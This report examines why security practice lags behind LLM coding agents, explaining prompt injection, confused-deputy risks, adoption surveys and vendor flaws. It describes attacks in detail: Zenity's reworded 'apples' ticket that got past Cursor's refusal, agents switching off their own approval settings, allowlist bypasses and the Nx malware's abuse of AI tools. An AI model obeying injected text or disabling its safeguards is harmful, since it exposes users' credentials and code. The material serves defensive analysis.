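# Why security practice lags behind LLM coding tools, and how to threat-model tools that read uncontrolled input

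## Why can text that an LLM tool reads take control of it?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts how a sequence of text continues, one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. An LLM tool is a product in which an LLM reads text and produces output that software or a person acts on. Examples include chatbots, email summarisers and programs that sort support tickets. Coding agents, such as Cursor, OpenAI Codex and Claude Code, are LLM tools that read a codebase, edit files and run commands in a loop, with some or no human approval.

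A coding agent reads source files, bug reports, web pages and program logs, many of them written by people its owner has never met. Uncontrolled input is any content reaching the model that someone outside the owner's authority could have written or changed without review. A stranger who puts the right sentence into a bug report can change what the agent does on a developer's machine. These attacks are a separate problem from flaws in the code that models write, which reviewers can look for in the finished program.

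### One turn of a coding agent

Suppose a developer types: "The login test fails. Find out why and fix it." The model cannot open a file or run a test. It only produces text, and ordinary software around it does the rest, in a cycle:

1. The software assembles a prompt. It combines the system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions to the model), details such as the current folder, the project's rules file and the developer's request. In Codex the request is only the bottom layer of a much larger prompt, as ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes.
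2. The model processes the whole sequence and outputs a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format for an action such as opening a file or running the tests.
3. The software carries out the request.
4. The software adds the result, perhaps a file's contents or an error message, to the sequence and sends everything back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model's output is a final answer instead of another tool call.

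The rules file in step 1 is a project file, such as AGENTS.md or .cursorrules, that the agent loads as standing instructions. A typical one specifies the test command and the preferred code style. It is usually stored in the repository, so anyone who can change the repository can change the agent's instructions.

In step 3, the agent acts on the text it has read. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary*, an account of attacks on coding agents, describes agents that act with the same access and permissions as the signed-in user. Many tools ask the developer for approval before running a command. If the developer turns on the auto-run setting, the agent runs commands without asking. The agent in the example could then install a missing package and rerun the login test while the developer is at lunch.

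All of this text enters the context window, the single sequence that the model processes at once, where instructions and data are mixed. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Each call can add more text to the window, and when the developer sends a follow-up message, the software sends the earlier calls and their outputs again. A line from a web page that the agent fetched in the first minute may therefore still be in the window an hour later, unless the software has trimmed it to stay within the window's fixed maximum size.

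Much of the text an LLM tool reads comes from other systems. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting LLM tools to outside programs and data. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article for software teams, describes an MCP server as a type of programming interface made for LLMs, which can provide access to anything from a tiny local script to a full service such as GitHub. If the developer asks about the latest issue (a bug report or request in the project's tracker), the agent queries the tracker's MCP server and adds the issue's text to the context, probably with a label saying it is for information only. The context then contains the vendor's instructions, the developer's request and a stranger's bug report in a single sequence of text.

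Security engineers would look here for a trust boundary, a point where data or control passes between parties with different authority. In a conventional web application, they can usually find it in the code where form input arrives and put a check there. In a coding agent, the developer's instructions and text written by strangers share one context window, and the model has no mechanism that enforces the boundary between them.

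### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. *Reducing The Impact of Prompt Injection Attacks Through Design* (Hamiel, 2023) demonstrates it with a toy classifier that should answer True if a piece of text contains the word "attack" and False otherwise. The correct answers for the three inputs were False, True, True, but with an injection in the input, the program answered False, True, False.

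The program reported that the third input did not contain the word, although it did. An ordinary text search could not fail this way, because it compares characters and nothing in the text can alter the comparison. The LLM received the task and the text together, so the text could alter the task. The attacker only needed to be able to supply the kind of text the program was built to read, without a password or a software bug. If the classifier had been screening messages for a security team, the attacker's message would have passed.

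Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types the text into the tool, and indirect when the attacker leaves it in material that the model will read later and the victim triggers it with an ordinary request. Hamiel's classifier is vulnerable to the direct form if its text comes from someone at the keyboard, and to the indirect form if it comes from a source such as a log file. The indirect form is a bigger problem for coding agents because the attacker needs no access to the tool. On many public projects, for example, anyone with an account can open an issue.

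In an example from *Agentic AI and Security*, the latest issue on a project includes a request to post the developer's private keys on a public website. When the developer asks the agent what the latest issue is, the request enters the context window with the rest of the issue, and the model may act on it. Model output varies from run to run, so an injection that fails once can succeed on the next attempt. Vendors also steer their tools towards such material for good reasons. The Cursor system prompt that NVIDIA reproduces described issues and pull requests (proposed changes to a project) as containing useful information, and included an instruction to fetch their full details when they looked relevant.

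A toy from May 2023 can't be used to measure how often current products fail, and those products now have some resistance to crude injections. NVIDIA's researchers, who presented their work at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, planted a malicious command in an issue on a repository they had set up for the purpose. A demonstration agent from Anthropic ran the command, but Cursor refused and warned the user. The researchers then disguised the attack as a harmless-looking pull request, and Cursor ran their code when asked to review the request. This gave them remote code execution, which means an attacker can run code of their choice on someone else's machine. On a developer's machine, that can give the attacker access to source code and stored login credentials.

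### Why the database remedy does not carry over

SQL injection is an older problem that looks similar. Many websites keep their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds each command by pasting a visitor's entry, such as a surname, into a half-written command. If the entry contains characters that end the surname early, the database treats what follows as part of the command. This can let a visitor read or change the whole database.

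The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the surname separately. The database determines the command's structure without using the surname, so no surname can change that structure.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 8 December 2025, calls the comparison between the two dangerous. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, had noticed that many people with web security experience assumed the two problems were alike, which can undermine their defences. In his example, a recruiter's LLM tool scores CVs, and one candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve it for interview. This looks like SQL injection at first, but a database engine handles commands differently from data, and parameterised queries rely on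 that difference. An LLM has no such difference to rely on, because "there is only ever 'next token'".

A database's grammar determines what counts as a command, but whether a sentence works as an instruction to an LLM depends on patterns the model learned in training and applies to everything in the context window, including any labels on the text. Hamiel made this point in 2023 about the interface to OpenAI's models, which asks programmers to label each message as coming from the system, the user or the assistant. All the messages still reach the model at once, and injection worked despite the labels.

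Developers also want these tools to follow some of the instructions in the text they read. A developer who asks an agent to fix a bug usually wants it to follow the reproduction steps in the bug report, and a project's documentation may contain build instructions that the agent needs to follow. Even if that text were reliably labeled as data, the agent would still have to determine which instructions in it to carry out. Databases don't have this problem because nobody wants them to execute a stored value, such as a surname, as a command.

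Researchers at UC Berkeley have tried to build a counterpart to the parameterised query for LLMs, called "structured queries". IBM's *How to prevent prompt injection attacks* explains that a front end converts the system prompt and the user's data into special formats, which the model is trained to read. In early tests, some injections succeeded much less often, but other techniques still got through. This is to be expected, because training only makes the model less likely to follow injected text, whereas a database given a parameterised query never runs the data as a command.

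David C thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never have a complete remedy of the kind that SQL injection has. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025), an academic paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, takes a similar view. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, it says that general-purpose agents are unlikely to be able to offer reliable safety guarantees while they and their defences rely on the current class of language models. Both judgements concern present-day models and might not hold for a different kind. The paper's judgement also leaves room for narrower tools, and the paper proposes designs that give up some usefulness in exchange for provable resistance to injection.

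Prompt injection has no equivalent of the parameterised query, and the history of SQL injection makes that more worrying. SQL injection attacks were first described in the 1990s and, by David C's account, peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL but few had protected themselves. A decade of breaches then led to safer defaults. He warns that a similar wave may follow if developers build LLMs into most applications without designing for prompt injection.

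### The confused deputy

David C suggests the confused deputy as a better comparison than SQL injection. A confused deputy is a program that has authority someone else lacks, and that this person tricks into using it for them. For example, a stranger can open an issue on a public project but cannot read the maintainer's private keys or publish code in the maintainer's name. The maintainer's coding agent may be able to do both. If the text of the issue steers the agent, the stranger can do both through the agent without breaking into anything.

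The NCSC has since co-written a longer document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand. It describes several invented cases. In one, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, because its permissions allow it to. In another, an attacker compromises a low-risk tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit log records the actions under the agent's trusted identity, which delays detection. NVIDIA's experiment with Cursor followed the same pattern on a real product.

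Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making the program check who is asking, and what that person may do, before it uses its authority. The software around a coding agent has little to check, because a tool call that requests the contents of a key file looks the same whether the developer's question or the stranger's issue prompted it. David C therefore calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, since they cannot remove the risk. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for an LLM.

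Three terms from software analysis help trace a possible attack. A source is a place where input enters, such as an issue tracker. A sink is an action or output that an attacker can use to do harm, such as a shell command or a message to an outside server. Taint marks data that uncontrolled input has influenced, and everything derived from that data. An analyst can follow a value through ordinary code and see which results depend on it. But any passage in a context window may influence whatever the model produces afterwards, so it is safer to treat all later output as tainted. NVIDIA similarly recommends that designers "assume prompt injection", meaning they should suppose that an attacker can control the model's output and everything that follows from it. David C measures the possible damage by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

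Each new connection adds to an agent's attack surface, which is the set of points where an attacker can try to influence the agent or extract something from it. For an agent that reads one private repository, the attack surface is mainly the text that contributors and the people who write its imported packages can supply. Web search adds anyone who can publish a page. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that every component widens the attack surface, and they single out web search as a way for outside text to enter the prompt.

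A threat model is a written account of what needs protection, who might attack it, by which paths, and what blocks each path. For a coding agent, one entry might cover the key that publishes the company's software. Anyone with an account on the issue tracker could try to reach that key by writing an issue whose text enters the agent's context window and leads it to run a shell command. Keeping the key off the machine where the agent runs would block that path. In 2023, Hamiel recommended some threat modelling before development begins. The NCSC asked for it in May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, and again on 20 August, in interim advice that followed several incidents in which AI models had carried out unsanctioned or unintended activity. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that,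 under the August advice, threat modelling should cover the agent's prompts, tools and networks, and the services it can reach. The NCSC also tells organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards inside a model or an agent framework, because attackers may get around them.

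## How far does security practice lag behind adoption?

The complaint that security lags behind adoption covers three separate problems. Vendors ship features before hardening them, organisations adopt the tools before setting controls, and security staff lack tested methods for this kind of software. An organisation can solve one and still suffer from another. For example, a careful employer cannot fix a faulty approval prompt inside a product, and even a well-built product does little to protect a developer who has switched its prompts off. Figures on organisations' controls and on real attacks are scarce, although several large surveys count the developers who use coding agents and researchers have examined a number of products in detail.

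### How many developers use coding agents

In the annual survey by Stack Overflow (2025), a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of respondents used or planned to use AI tools in their development process, and 51% of professional developers used them daily. These figures cover every kind of AI tool, including chatbots that cannot access a developer's files.

The site's 2026 survey collected 30,903 valid responses from 169 countries between 23 June and 5 August. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) reports that 65.9% of the 17,464 people who answered the question about AI use had coding assistants or agents, a category that combines agents with simpler tools that only suggest code. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 17.2% used no AI tools.

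This does not show a fall from 84%, because the older figure included people who only planned to use AI, and Stack Overflow has since changed the question. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), respondents used to answer a question about AI tools in their development process, whereas in 2026 they ticked the kinds of tool they used in their role at work. The 2026 survey also stopped asking whether they were developers by profession. In every year, the respondents were volunteers recruited mainly through Stack Overflow's own website, blog and email list.

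For *AI Coding Agents* (2026), JetBrains, which makes programming software, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. It found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. The share using Claude Code had risen from 18% in January to 39%, and the share using Codex from 3% to 16%. JetBrains sells coding agents itself, so it has an interest in high figures. It reweighted the answers by region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with its own products. This corrects for some imbalances in the sample, but would not correct for AI enthusiasts being more willing to respond.

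Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a smaller survey, found much lower use. Of the 1,100 developers and other working people surveyed in late April, 59% used agents at work at any frequency, up from 31% in the 2025 annual survey. The difference from JetBrains' 90% is probably partly due to the sample, which included executives, academic researchers and students. The exact level of use is therefore uncertain, but both companies recorded growth that few kinds of workplace software achieve in a year.

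Many of these developers also use agents for a large part of their work. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), a Chinese news report on JetBrains' full annual survey of 28,945 developers, says that more than half of employed developers who use coding agents had their help on over 60% of development tasks in the previous month. Libnanews describes a technical note in which Uber attributed more than 70% of its requests for code changes to agents in August 2026. That figure is self-reported, and Uber's engineers still approve or take over the work at certain points in the process.

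### What organisations do to control them

The available figures come from questions about related topics rather than security controls themselves. A survey that measured controls properly would ask organisations whether they know which coding agents their developers run, whether they restrict what those agents can reach, and whether they run them in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine. It would also ask whether anyone had written a threat model before the organisation adopted the tool.

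The best evidence that security practice doesn't simply lag behind adoption comes from Stack Overflow's April survey, in which 60% of respondents blocked agents from making unapproved changes to a system and 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. Developers also appear cautious in the larger 2026 survey, where only 6.6% were willing to trust AI with important decisions. Prashanth Chandrasekar, Stack Overflow's chief executive, told reporters that developers' scepticism now acts as a safeguard.

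An organisation can't treat that caution as a control, because it depends on individual habits, which vary. If 60% of developers block unapproved changes, a company with fifty developers may well have several who don't, and an attacker needs only one of them to hold a valuable key. The scepticism is also mostly about whether the output is correct, so a developer who reads every line of an agent's code before accepting it can still miss that the agent sent a file to an outside server while working.

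Concern about security has also fallen as use has grown. The share of respondents who strongly agreed that security concerns were a barrier to using agents dropped from 56% in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey to 44% in April 2026. Users may worry less because the products improved, or because they got used to them. The two samples differ, so some of the drop may not reflect a change in opinion.

Atlassian, which sells software to development teams, surveyed 1,155 individual contributors and 405 IT and development leaders about AI strategy. IT Masters Mag's *Atlassian* (2026) reports that about 95% of each group said their organisation actively used AI in its engineering work, but only 17% of developers and 23% of leaders described a clear AI strategy that their organisation applied throughout software delivery. This only suggests that security practice lags behind adoption, because a company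 without an AI strategy can still have strict rules on credentials, and a detailed strategy may not mention security.

According to @IT's *「JavaScriptを抜いた」 10年かけて首位になった言語は？* (2026), 51% of technical managers in JetBrains' annual survey said their organisation tracked token consumption, the amount of text its models process. This was the most common way to judge the effects of AI. An organisation could use these records to start an inventory of its tools, but they would miss any tool that a developer runs on a private account, and they don't show what an agent was allowed to access.

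Small organisations may be in a worse position than large ones. IT之家 reports that 54% of developers in small organisations said more than 80% of their colleagues used AI, compared with 37% in large organisations. A small company is also less likely to have a security team that could review the tools before developers use them.

Adoption by organisations has been measured more than once, but none of these figures on controls has an earlier value for comparison. It is plausible that controls have fallen behind, given how quickly use has grown, but surveys like these can't show by how much because they don't measure how quickly controls have changed.

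### What researchers found inside the products

The evidence about vendors is firmer, because researchers can test the products. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) at KAIST, a university in South Korea, examined eight widely used coding agents. They used a proxy to record the traffic between each agent and its model, triggered the agent's tools with test prompts, and read or reverse-engineered the program where they could. They considered one attacker who controls files in the project folder and another who has no access to the machine and can only plant text on a web page or in an issue.

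All eight agents had at least one opening for indirect prompt injection. The researchers listed 15 security issues and combined them to run arbitrary commands in five agents and extract files from anywhere on the machine in four. These attacks entered through web content and had to succeed without user approval.

Many of the 15 issues were ordinary programming mistakes. Five concerned the code that inspects a command before running it, which in some agents missed a second command attached to a harmless one. One agent kept its approval setting in a project file that it could edit without asking, so injected text could lead it to switch off approval for everything that followed. Another let the model mark which commands needed approval, so anyone who could steer the model could also influence that decision.

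These mistakes are evidence of lag because vendors know how to fix them. Prompt injection has no complete remedy yet, so it would be unfair to call vendors late for not supplying one. But a vendor can move a settings file out of the agent's reach or write a stricter command parser, and several had released their products without doing so. The developers who told Stack Overflow that they block unapproved changes rely on these settings and parsers.

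Vendors declined to fix some of the issues the researchers reported, calling them intended behaviour. Their main argument was that the user triggers the attack by asking the agent to fetch a page or open a repository. The researchers' table of disclosures leaves these issues out. It lists two issues that had been fixed and given CVE numbers (entries in a public catalogue of known software flaws), three that duplicated flaws others had already reported (two, according to the paper's text), and ten marked only as reported.

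Lee and colleagues reply that developers normally search the web and copy repositories. Their argument about the danger is stronger, since a product made for reading other people's material should be safe to use for that purpose. But whoever is right, a vendor that regards a behaviour as intended will not patch it, so the organisation using the tool has to block the path itself.

A second group measured how often an attack works once the hostile text is in place. Liu, Zhao and colleagues describe the results of their 2025 study, *Your AI, My Shell*, in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026). They built a testing program with 314 attack texts covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. The program loaded a poisoned rules file into one of five real codebases, gave Cursor or GitHub Copilot a normal task, and recorded the commands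 the assistant ran.

The attacks succeeded in 41% to 84% of cases, depending on the setup. Success rates were similar across programming languages, and the attacks worked with several underlying models. Turning off the assistant's access to the command line did not fully solve the problem, because the assistant could still write harmful calls into source code that the developer would later run. One assistant also improved on an injected instruction to look for cloud credentials, first searching the whole disk and then narrowing the search to the user's home folder.

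These rates apply only when a developer has already imported a poisoned rules file, which favours the attacker because rules files are meant to instruct the agent. The study can't show how often developers import such files, or how well the same text would work from a web page. It tested Cursor 1.2.2 and Copilot 1.102 with models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025.

Products differ a good deal in how well they resist prompt injection. In *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) compared seven programs that connect to MCP servers. They concentrated on tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. The model reads the description to choose a tool, so the instructions can take effect before anyone has used the tool. They planted controlled attack texts, intercepted the resulting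 tool calls, and checked each program for six protections, including user warnings, sandboxing and audit logs.

Huang and colleagues found strong guardrails in Claude Desktop, while Cursor was highly susceptible to several forms of the attack. In a separate rating based on published reports, they put Claude Desktop and Claude Code at low to medium risk, Gemini CLI at medium, Cursor and Continue at medium to high, and Cline at high. Langflow, a tool for building LLM applications, ranged from low to high. The spread suggests that vendors could have done more with available techniques, since some competitors did. The ratings need some care, however, because the researchers counted a history of severe flaws against a product, and a popular tool that many people probe will collect a longer history than an obscure one of the same quality.

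### Whether vendors fixed the flaws, and what the counts mean

Outsiders cannot check what happened to most of the flaws that *Takedown* reports. The researchers concealed the names of the eight agents while disclosure was under way. They also masked the two CVE numbers they had, and they had none for the other flaws.

The record for named products is clearer. Liu and colleagues list published flaws in Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Codex, Windsurf and Zed. Of the four they describe in Cursor, two affect version 1.7 and earlier, one affects versions before 2.0, and one affects versions before 2.3. Version limits like these normally mean that the next version contains a fix, so the vendor appears to repair individual flaws after they are discovered. But similar flaws kept appearing. The last of the four let certain commands bypass the allowlist, which names the commands an agent may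 run without asking, even when it was empty. Lee and colleagues had found a faulty allowlist check in one of their agents the year before.

Attackers could exploit some flaws before the developer did anything careless. In one version of Claude Code, a poisoned project file could trigger code before the project trust dialog appeared. In GitHub Copilot, text hidden in a source file could lead the assistant to change its own settings so that terminal commands no longer needed approval.

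The growing number of CVEs is an unreliable measure of the lag because it depends heavily on how many people are looking for flaws. A product that gains millions of users in a year will attract bug hunters even if its quality stays the same. Other people had already found at least two of the 15 issues in *Takedown*, which is a small sign that researchers converge on the same products. The count can also be too low, because a flaw may never receive a CVE number if nobody reports it or if the vendor regards it as intended behaviour.

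A better measure would run the same tests on successive versions of the same products. If the success rates that Liu and colleagues recorded had fallen steadily since 2025 while the agents could still do as much, that would be good evidence that vendors are catching up. Their 2026 article restates the original results but doesn't repeat the experiment on newer versions.

### Whether security staff have methods to use

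Security engineers have few tested procedures for examining a coding agent before approving it. Lee and colleagues described most of the earlier analyses they compared with their own as fragmented or ad hoc. Earlier researchers had typically studied one component or followed one attack from start to finish, and none of the work in the comparison covered more than two agents. Some important components, such as approval by a model, had not been analyzed at all. Academics have an incentive to criticize earlier work when presenting their own, but Huang and colleagues made much the same complaint about MCP programs six months later.

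The method used for *Takedown* would be hard for an ordinary security team to copy. It required reverse engineering, and two of the agents ran partly on their vendors' servers, where the researchers could only observe behaviour from outside. The researchers expect that extending the analysis to other kinds of LLM tool would take substantial manual effort. The results also go out of date quickly, because vendors often release new versions. An organisation that had thoroughly reviewed Cursor 1.2.2 would have needed to review several later versions too, some of which had new features and new flaws.

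Even basic security responsibilities were unsettled. When a model requests a tool, either the model provider's interface or the agent should check that the agent is allowed to use it. Lee and colleagues found that the interfaces for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok made this check but Anthropic's did not, and no standard specified which should do it. An agent that relied on the provider could therefore run a tool that its user had disabled.

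The shortage extends to defences. Liu and colleagues call for stronger evidence about which defences help in practice. They also call for tests that record what an agent does to a system, because many existing tests evaluate only the text a model produces.

All this evidence is about published research. Large companies may have developed good methods that they haven't published. No survey of security teams has established how common that is, and this problem is the hardest of the three to quantify.

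### Attacks seen outside the laboratory

Researchers carried out nearly all of the attacks described so far on machines they controlled. Their demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, and sometimes easy, but not that criminals use them. Criminals may have easier ways to steal the same credentials.

In August 2025, attackers compromised Nx, a popular software build tool, and added malware to it. Admin By Request's *Are AI Coding Assistants Quietly Rewriting Threat Models?* reports that the malware looked for AI command-line tools on each victim's computer, including Claude Code, Gemini and Amazon Q. It ran any it found with permission checks turned off and used them to search for credentials. The attackers obtained more than a thousand valid credentials, including GitHub tokens. Admin By Request sells software that limits users' privileges, and its account does not separate the credentials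 found by the AI tools from those the malware collected by other means.

The Nx attack shows that criminals had noticed how much access coding agents have. The attackers were already running their own code on the victim's machine, so the attack is weaker evidence about prompt injection, in which a stranger's text takes control of an agent during a developer's ordinary work. The compromise of Cline, another coding agent, is a closer example of prompt injection.

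Attackers have also published malicious skills for agents. A skill is a package of instructions that a user can add to an agent for a particular task. Snyk, a security company, scanned 3,984 of them. According to Liu and colleagues, 13.4% contained critical security issues, and 91% of the skills that Snyk confirmed as malicious combined prompt injection with conventional malware. Publishing a skill required little more than a text file and a week-old GitHub account. The findings are evidence that people wrote skills to do harm, but the scan didn't measure how many users installed them or lost anything as a result. Snyk also sells products that address the problem.

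Huang and colleagues cite Microsoft's Security Response Center for the claim that indirect prompt injection is among the most common techniques in real incidents. They give no count, so readers cannot tell how many of those incidents involved coding agents or ended in a loss.

Few such attacks have been confirmed, but this is only weak reassurance because the agent's commands can look like the developer's own, which makes the attacks hard to recognise afterwards. Admin By Request notes that most coding assistants log their actions, but that these logs rarely reach the records security staff use to monitor the rest of a computer. An investigator may therefore discover that someone stole a key without learning that the theft began with a sentence in a bug report.

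## Why does security practice fall behind?

*Takedown* (Lee et al.) reports both ordinary programming mistakes and openings for prompt injection in the coding agents tested. Some of the lag comes from how language models process text, and the rest comes from repeated old mistakes, commercial pressure and disagreement about who is responsible for security.

### Filters and tests are weaker against language

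Before displaying a stranger's comment on a page, a web programmer escapes it by replacing the characters that have a special meaning to the browser with harmless equivalents. This works because the list of special characters is short and well known. English has no such list, because almost any sentence can work as an instruction to a model. A filter that removed every possible instruction from a bug report would leave very little of the report.

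Vendors therefore try to recognise harmful requests by their meaning, but attackers can reword a request until it gets through. Marina Simakov, a researcher at the AI security company Zenity, demonstrated this in August 2025. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how she connected Cursor to Jira, a widely used issue tracker, through an MCP server and turned on auto-run. Many companies automatically copy customers' emails from a support system such as Zendesk into Jira, so an outsider can create a Jira ticket by emailing the support address.

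Simakov first wrote a ticket requesting the API keys (passwords that programs use to identify themselves to each other) in the repository. When she asked Cursor to handle the ticket, it declined and cited good security practice. She then rewrote the ticket to request "apples" and described what the keys looked like without naming them. This time Cursor found a login token in the repository and sent it out.

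She also tested whether a ticket could get Cursor to access files outside the repository. She put dummy cloud credentials in her home folder and switched on Cursor's protection for external files, which did not stop Cursor from reading them. Cursor rejected several tickets before one disguised as a troubleshooting request succeeded. Auto-run was off for this test, so Cursor stopped just before sending the credentials to an outside website.

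Fixes that target particular wording have the same limit. SC Media's security conference report *Black Hat* (2025) describes how Simakov's colleague Tamir Ishay Sharbat emailed instructions to a customer-service agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The agent replied with records from the customer database. Microsoft blocked the prompts he used and paid Zenity a reward. But Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, didn't think this solved the problem, because an attacker could phrase the same instructions differently.

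A case from June 2026 shows that newer products still have the problem. Tenet Security, which sells protection for AI agents, planted instructions in error reports sent to Sentry, a service that collects crash reports from running software. Anyone can submit a report because the required credential is public by design. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports that, by Tenet's count, 85% of attacks succeeded across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the planted commands even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, Sentry responded by filtering the specific text Tenet had used, but other wording would presumably get past the filter.

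Testing is also harder. In *From Prompts to Pwns*, the slides for NVIDIA's Black Hat talk, Lynch and Harang (2025) classify applications by how much of the data flow a designer can know in advance. If an application makes a fixed chain of calls, the designer knows the whole flow. If it can branch but never loops, the designer can still trace every path. A coding agent loops, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. An agent that chose among ten tools at each of twenty steps could follow 10^20 different sequences, not counting variation in what it writes in each call.

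Because a model's output varies from run to run, passing a test once is also poor evidence of safety. Suppose an injection works on 5% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tests it once has a 95% chance of missing it, and someone who tests it twenty times still has a 36% chance. An attacker whose text reaches fifty agents has a 92% chance of at least one success. A tester would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of catching the injection, and would have to start again for each new wording or model.

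Filters are still useful. Cursor refused the first command that NVIDIA planted and several of Simakov's tickets, which slowed the attackers and would probably have stopped a careless one. Security teams can also test the software around the model in the usual way, because whether a sandbox allows a connection to an unknown server doesn't depend on how the request is worded. Lynch and Harang recommend several long-established principles for that software, including giving each program only the access it needs and adding further defences in case one fails. Vendors can't patch prompt injection because of the nature of language, but that doesn't explain why some neglected these older protections.

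### How a pull request exposed CodeRabbit's keys

CodeRabbit uses an LLM to review pull requests and posts comments for developers. In August 2025 its GitHub app had more than 80,000 installations, and CodeRabbit claimed on its website to have a million repositories under review. In *How We Exploited CodeRabbit*, Nils Amiet (2025) explains how he took control of one of CodeRabbit's servers in January 2025. Amiet is a researcher at Kudelski Security, where Nathan Hamiel directs research.

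Besides the LLM, CodeRabbit runs dozens of static analysers, which are programs that inspect code for mistakes. One of them, Rubocop, checks Ruby code. Its configuration file can name an extension, which is additional Ruby code that Rubocop loads and runs. CodeRabbit looked for this file in the repository under review, so someone opening a pull request could choose code for Rubocop to run.

Amiet signed up for a free trial, created a private repository and opened a pull request containing a configuration file and an extension he had written. CodeRabbit had a sandbox for its tools, but Rubocop was running outside it on a production server. The extension collected the server's environment variables (settings a program receives from the system that starts it) and sent them to a machine Amiet controlled. The variables included keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the address and password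 of a database, and the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub app.

The app's private key was the most valuable of these. Anyone who holds such a key can generate temporary access tokens at will and act as the app in every account that has installed it. CodeRabbit's users had given the app permission to read and write their code, so an attacker with the key could have copied private repositories, changed the code in them, or replaced a project's downloadable releases with malware. The attacker could also have accessed CodeRabbit's own private repositories, because the company used its product on its own code.

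Amiet says the key gave him write access to a million repositories, but that figure is probably too high. It comes from CodeRabbit's website, and he notes that it likely includes repositories on GitLab and other platforms, where a GitHub key would not work (though the leaked variables also included a GitLab token). He confirmed that the method worked on a few installations but did not measure the full extent of his access, because listing every installation might have disrupted the service.

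While his code was running, CodeRabbit reviewed the pull request and posted a comment warning of a critical security risk. The warning was correct, but the analyser ran the code anyway, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have protected CodeRabbit's keys.

Kudelski Security reported the flaw on 24 January 2025. CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), written by its chief executive, calls running Rubocop outside the sandbox an oversight and accepts full responsibility. The company disabled Rubocop within an hour, replaced the relevant credentials within three hours, and moved Rubocop into the sandbox within twelve. It found no other service outside the sandbox and no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data. These are the company's own findings, but Amiet confirms that it responded the same day and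 praises how it handled the report.

CodeRabbit already had the right standard practice, which was to run tools in a sandbox, but it had no reliable way to enforce this for each of the dozens of tools it ran. It has since automated enforcement, which it says prevents any service from going into production outside the sandbox.

### How Qodo fixed the same flaw three times

Qodo makes a competing review tool, with an open-source version called Qodo Merge and a hosted version called Qodo Merge Pro. *How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) describes flaws that Amiet first wrote about in August 2024. People could change Qodo Merge's settings by commenting on a pull request. One setting was the web address to which the tool sent its GitHub requests and access token, so a stranger could change the address and receive the token.

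Qodo responded with a list of settings that comments could not change. But Dynaconf, the library that managed the settings, could evaluate small expressions inside a setting's value. Amiet used one to change the forbidden address without naming it in the usual way. Qodo added another entry to the list, and he found another expression that got around it.

He then examined the hosted version, which had more than 15,000 installations. He used the same Dynaconf feature to make the tool print its server's environment variables in a reply. They included a key with administrator rights over an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account, which would have let him create, change or delete anything in it. He reported this in April 2025, and Qodo pushed a fix the next day. This time it removed the underlying flaw by switching off the expressions.

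A few months later, Amiet noticed that a configuration file could also make Dynaconf run Python code. He used this to run his own code on the production server, where he found the same AWS key, which Qodo had not replaced since his earlier report. After he reported the new flaw in September, Qodo fixed it and replaced the key.

Qodo told Amiet that the AWS key was for a development environment with no customer data. Amiet replied with the names of machines and secrets in the account, some of which contained "prod", and Qodo said these were misnamed. Outsiders can't verify that, but the code Amiet had run on the production server could have accessed customers' repositories regardless of what the key gave access to.

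Qodo's list of forbidden settings failed for much the same reason that a filter for hostile prompts does. There were more ways to write the dangerous input than anyone had listed. Qodo could eventually turn off the feature that made the input dangerous, but Microsoft can't stop Copilot from following plain-language instructions without making it useless.

### How much of the problem is specific to AI

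Hamiel and Amiet covered CodeRabbit and Qodo in their August 2025 Black Hat talk, subtitled "Owning AI-Powered Tools With Old School Vulns". Hamiel said in The AI Summit's *Industry Veteran Nathan Hamiel Discusses AI Security Challenges and Opportunities* (2025) that "pretty much all" of their cases involved no prompt injection. One exception was an early attack on Qodo Merge, in which Amiet tricked the model into writing a command in a GitLab comment, and GitLab ran it with the tool's permissions.

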